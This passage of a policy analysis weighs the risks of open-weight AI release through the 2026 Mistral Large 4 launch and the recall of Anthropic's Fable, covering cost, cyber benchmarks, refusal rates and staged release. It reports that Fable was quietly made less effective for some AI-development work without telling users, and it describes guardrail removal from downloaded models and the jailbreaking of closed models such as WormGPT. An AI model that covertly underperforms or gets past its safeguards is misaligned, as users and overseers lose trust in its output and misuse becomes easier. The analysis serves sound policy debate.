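Fable also provides better evidence for Mensch's distrust than the retention rule does. At launch, Anthropic made the model less effective for some work on developing advanced language models without notifying the affected users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the technical document released with the model and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After criticism, the company apologized and made the restriction visible. Nobody can weaken a copy of a model this way after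 someone has downloaded it. But downloading a model does not rule out hidden behavior that its developer trained into it before publishing it, and Stock warned that someone could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets.

Suppliers also retire old models. A manufacturer that has spent months testing one version for a production line must then test its successor. If the manufacturer holds the weights, it can run the old version for as long as it has suitable hardware, though it also keeps any faults in that version.

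### What it costs to hold the weights

Mistral Large 4, the open-weight model that Mistral released in October, has a trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they take up a terabyte of memory, so the model has to be spread across several graphics processors. At the May hearing, Mensch estimated that renting half a processor costs €10,000 a year. At that rate, a server with eight processors would cost about €160,000 a year, excluding staff, whether or not it was in use. By contrast, he said one of Mistral's hosted models costs €1 per million tokens read and €3 per million written, so an occasional user pays very little.

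The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the preview version of Mistral's Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral says the finished model uses 47 percent fewer tokens per task than its Chinese rival GLM-5.3.

Customers who choose an open model also give up some performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Large 4 scored 41 percent and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, according to figures Nolan reported. Customers also depend on the developer for improvements, because few organizations can afford the training needed to improve a large model. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* contrasts this with the Linux operating system, which thousands of programmers improve by sending in corrections. Mensch promised in June that Mistral would release the weights of its coming models, but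 this helps customers only if the company does so.

These drawbacks are a strong argument against replacing closed models altogether, but a much weaker one against keeping an open model in reserve. A reserve model does not have to be the best available. GLM-5.2 only had to be good enough to read an attack log, and Hugging Face already had the machines and staff to run it. Nobody can withdraw a version a company has downloaded, so even an ageing model guarantees a minimum level of service. A small firm could keep a smaller model that runs on its own hardware, if it has first checked that the model can do the essential work.

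### Whether this makes AI safer

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* presents freedom from lock-in as a matter of competition and customer control, and for most customers that is right. An insurer that loses its chatbot for three weeks loses money, and its clients wait longer on the telephone. Uninterrupted access becomes a safety matter when people or critical systems depend on the model, as in a hospital, an army or a security team dealing with a break-in. Mensch's claim is strongest for these users, and Hugging Face is a real example of one.

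The power to withdraw a model can also protect people. When the US government decided in June that Fable was dangerous, Anthropic withdrew it for everyone the same day. On Anthropic's evidence, the flaw was minor and the recall achieved little. If the flaw had been serious, the order would have stopped attackers from using Fable. If Fable had been an open-weight model, anyone with a downloaded copy could have ignored the order.

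## Can bad actors use it too? The release of Mistral Large 4

Four months after the order against Fable, Mistral released a model that no government can recall and promoted its ability to find and reproduce software flaws.

### The preview and the release

On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API. Mistral said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. Until then, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave the planned date as 27 October. Mistral published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, so anyone could download the model and run it independently (Reuters, *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users*,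 2026).

In May 2024 Mensch told TIME that he did not foresee any model he would prefer to keep behind an API. Mistral kept Large 4 behind one for 23 days. The short delay does not contradict his answer, but it is a change from 2023, when Mistral released Mistral 7B without moderation. A developer who saw "only benefits" in publishing weights would have little reason to bring in state authorities before releasing them.

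Still, Mistral announced the release before the red-teaming was over, and did not say what finding would make it withhold the weights. According to Constantin, Mensch had told CNBC a week before the preview that Mistral would not slow down. Mistral also kept training the model while the testers worked. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, this training raised its score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28 to 41 percent. The testers therefore started with a noticeably weaker model than the one the public received.

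### Mistral's safety paperwork

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the same month as the TIME interview, Mistral and other developers formally promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below set thresholds. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that by July 2025 Mistral had published only a framework for moderating user inputs, without further testing of capabilities. They also note reports that Mistral had committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act.

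Under the code, developers of models with "systemic risk" must write a Safety and Security Framework. It must state, among other things, who in the company oversees and manages these risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Large 4 is probably such a model, because the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia processors for roughly two months, or 5.2 million seconds. If each processor averaged 10^15 operations per second, a plausible rate for this hardware, the total was about 2 × 10^25.

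Mistral's announcements do not show whether the company has written such a framework or a risk assessment for Large 4. The code does not require developers to publish these documents in full, so Mistral may have written them without making them public. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. That helps the regulator, but a hospital deciding whether to trust Large 4 cannot read a document that only the Commission holds. A corrective measure also cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.

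### What the scores measure

Mistral reported that the preview scored 82 percent on CyberGym-E2E, which it called the highest score of any model. In this test, a model has to reproduce and then patch real memory errors in open-source programs, the same type of flaw as Heartbleed. Two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero because they refused the task, so their scores don't show what they could do without their guardrails. The released version of Large 4 scored 79 percent, level with the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro and three points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

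CyberGym-E2E is one part of the Cyber Index compiled by Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm. The released model scored 51 percent on the full index. Mistral presented it as the leading open-weight model in defensive security, but a chart in the same announcement appears to put two others above it, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judged that Artificial Analysis's tests supported Mistral's cybersecurity claims but showed gaps in programming. It added that opening the weights had revealed little about the model's strengths and faults, but it was published one day after the release, too soon for much white-box work.

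Mistral also reported that, in its own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, up from 95 percent for the preview. It took the cyber-related prompts from three collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, and averaged the model's refusals. In Mistral's tests, the other open models' refusal rates ranged from 51 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 94 percent for Kimi K3.

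A refusal rate is the share of a fixed list of requests that a model declines. If each try at getting a harmful answer independently had the remaining 3.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.966^20).

The real figure could be far lower. If the model always answers 3.4 percent of the requests and always refuses the others, asking the same question 20 times gains nothing. The figure could also be far higher, because attackers learn from each refusal and change their approach. Cisco's testers succeeded far more often in longer conversations with Mistral Large 2 than with single prompts. An answer that counts as a success in such a test may still be too poor to help anyone commit a crime.

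### Guardrails that users can remove

All these figures describe the model as Mistral published it. The 96.6 percent no longer applies once someone removes the guardrails from a downloaded copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes removal as quick and cheap, and adds that a developer cannot undo an open release, although it can slow the spread by withdrawing the download.

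People do remove guardrails from open models. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Their availability doesn't show how many people use them for crime, since researchers, novelists and security teams also have reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

Thinking Machines, the start-up that worked with Bridgewater, publishes open-weight models itself and does not count refusals as a durable safeguard for them. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* instead considers what a model can do once the refusals are gone. Mistral was well placed to find this out for Large 4, because its partners had spent three weeks with a version whose moderation Mistral had already reduced. Outsiders would learn more about the danger of misuse from the partners' results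 than from the refusal rate.

### Mistral's replies

Mensch's oldest reply is that nobody has banned the C language, although people can write malware in it. AI, he told TIME, is "only a more abstract way of defining software". The comparison is fair in that both C and a language model are general tools whose makers cannot foresee every use. But a more abstract tool also requires less knowledge from its user. A C compiler only translates a program that somebody has already worked out, and it will not show a programmer where the flaw in a bank's software is or how to exploit it. Large 4 can look for the flaw itself when asked in ordinary French.

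Metasploit is a better comparison for Mensch's purposes. It is a free collection of ready-made attack programs that security teams use to test their own networks and that criminals also use. It has been openly available for more than twenty years, which shows that a society can tolerate public tools that do supply skill. However, Metasploit mostly contains attacks on flaws that defenders already know about, while a capable model can help its user find new flaws.

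In October Mistral also argued that attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models, getting past the guardrails without altering the model. Attackers certainly do this. In June 2025 researchers at the security company Cato Networks described two chatbots offered to criminals under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an earlier open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on Grok, a closed model from xAI. Evidently one seller found open weights useful, but they weren't necessary to offer such a chatbot. The case shows that a criminal market exists, but not how much damage the buyers did or whether they could have done it without AI.

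A closed supplier can still respond by closing an account and repairing the weakness, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards. The attacker then has to start again. Someone with a downloaded model has to defeat the guardrails only once and can then share the result.

Mistral's argument is also hard to reconcile with its complaint that closed models refuse legitimate security work. If closed models' guardrails stopped nobody, defenders could get past them too. Both claims can be true if attackers try harder than defenders, who have contracts to respect. But then the guardrails make attackers spend more time and effort, and releasing a model's weights removes that protection.

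The argument that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers has better evidence, including Hugging Face's experience after its breach. Stanciuc reports that some of Mistral's customers already use Large 4 to look for ways to break into their own applications. In a statement that Mistral published, the consulting firm Booz Allen said the model detected as many vulnerabilities in source code as other leading cyber models. Orange Cyberdefense plans to test it in depth.

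But defenders could have had the model without a public release. During the preview, vetted partners used a less restricted version than the public, and Mistral could have continued that arrangement or sent them the weights privately. A public release also reaches small companies that no supplier would think of vetting, but it reaches every attacker too. Whether it helps defenders more than attackers depends on how fast defenders fix the flaws they find. A software company can scan its own code before shipping it, but a town hall with an old server and no security staff may not install a patch for months, and an attacker needs to find only one such server.

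Mensch's final reply is that rules should govern applications. This works for companies with a product on the market. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms, the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5, an earlier open-weight model, makes the organizations that deploy it primarily responsible for safety measures.

A person running a private copy has no product for a regulator to inspect. Mistral's usage policy forbids using its products to create malware, but Mistral cannot see what happens on someone else's machine. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged military use of Meta's open models in China despite a ban in the licence. Criminal law still applies to the private user, though usually only after the harm. Rules can also cover some of the services this user depends on, such as processor rental. For biological threats, Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening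 of orders for synthetic DNA. Such controls would work whichever model the person used, but they are not rules on applications.

### How much a release adds

None of these replies settles whether publishing Large 4 did more harm than good. That depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools and information. A dangerous capability adds little risk if an equally capable model is already free to download.

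The most useful experiment on cyber misuse would compare two equally skilled groups of attackers, one using Large 4 without its guardrails and the other using the best alternatives already available, including jailbroken closed models. Researchers would record how many systems in a test network each group broke into, how long it took and what it cost. They would also have to measure how much Large 4 speeds up defenders' repairs.

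Until someone does this, the Cyber Index is a rough guide. If two downloadable models already score higher than Large 4, attackers have probably gained little from its release. But the index measures how well a model finds and repairs flaws, not how well it helps someone break into a network. Mistral has also released a compressed version that runs on four high-end Nvidia processors, which cuts costs for attackers as much as for defenders.

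Comparison with existing models also lets each developer truthfully say that its release adds little to the last one, even as the series as a whole adds a great deal. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore call the baseline "a moving target". A fixed threshold, such as success at a defined attack without expert help, would not move with each release.

Assessing biological misuse requires different evidence, from tests of whether people without laboratory training get further on a harmless stand-in task with the model than with a search engine and older models. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues compared two reports, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organization RAND. Both reports concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself and that users still needed considerable expertise, but RAND was more worried about how quickly models were approaching expert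 level.

That gives some support to Mensch's 2024 remark that fears about bioweapons lacked evidence, but models have improved a great deal since then. Mistral's 96.6 percent figure covers only cyber requests, so it isn't evidence about bioweapons. The tolerance for error should also be lower than in cybersecurity, because a software company can sometimes distribute a patch within hours, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer.

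Developers can measure a model's worst-case risks before releasing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025 by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and released it. In 2026, Thinking Machines made versions of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small that complied with harmful requests, and tested them on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. These versions performed about as well as existing open models. Four outside organizations also tested the models and reported no capability that would meaningfully increase the risk.

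Both companies judged their own products and compared them with models already available. Thinking Machines says that Inkling is not among the most capable models, so its test of Inkling is no substitute for testing Large 4. But the test does show that a company with a commercial interest in open weights can run such a test and publish the conclusion before users have to take the model on trust.

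### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer can also filter harmful documents out of the training data, so that the model never learns what they contain. An attacker who removes the guardrails from such a model then gains much less. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found in 2025 that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defenses added after training. The filtered model lost little of its general performance.

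Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. Thinking Machines points out that much biological knowledge consists of specific details, such as protocols and reagents, that a model learns from particular documents. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so filtering it out would ruin the model as a coding assistant, and Mistral sells Large 4 on its coding skills. Even in biology, a capable model might work out some of what the filter removed, and a user could supply missing documents in the prompt. Mistral keeps its training data secret, so outsiders cannot check directly whether it filtered such material out for Large 4.

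### Tiered and staged release

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the evidence about each model determines how open it should be. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a set risk threshold, only verified researchers would get its weights, much as UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they use the model without receiving the weights.

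This would preserve part of what Mensch wants, because a verified hospital or security team could keep a copy that nobody could switch off. But somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and that decision could become as political as the June order against Fable. The barrier also might not last, since one verified user could leak the file to everyone.

Thinking Machines prefers to widen access in stages. Defenders get the model first, through an API, to repair their systems. Vetted defenders and researchers may then fine-tune it or examine its internals, and the public gets monitored access. The developer releases the weights only if the evidence at each stage supports going further, and can hold a model back until defenses have improved.

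Mistral's three weeks in October resembled the early stages of this plan, with vetted testers and a moderated public preview. But Mistral had already promised to release the weights by the end of the month, whereas Thinking Machines insists that the stages need not end in open release. Thinking Machines' plan is still incomplete, because the company has yet to decide what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next.
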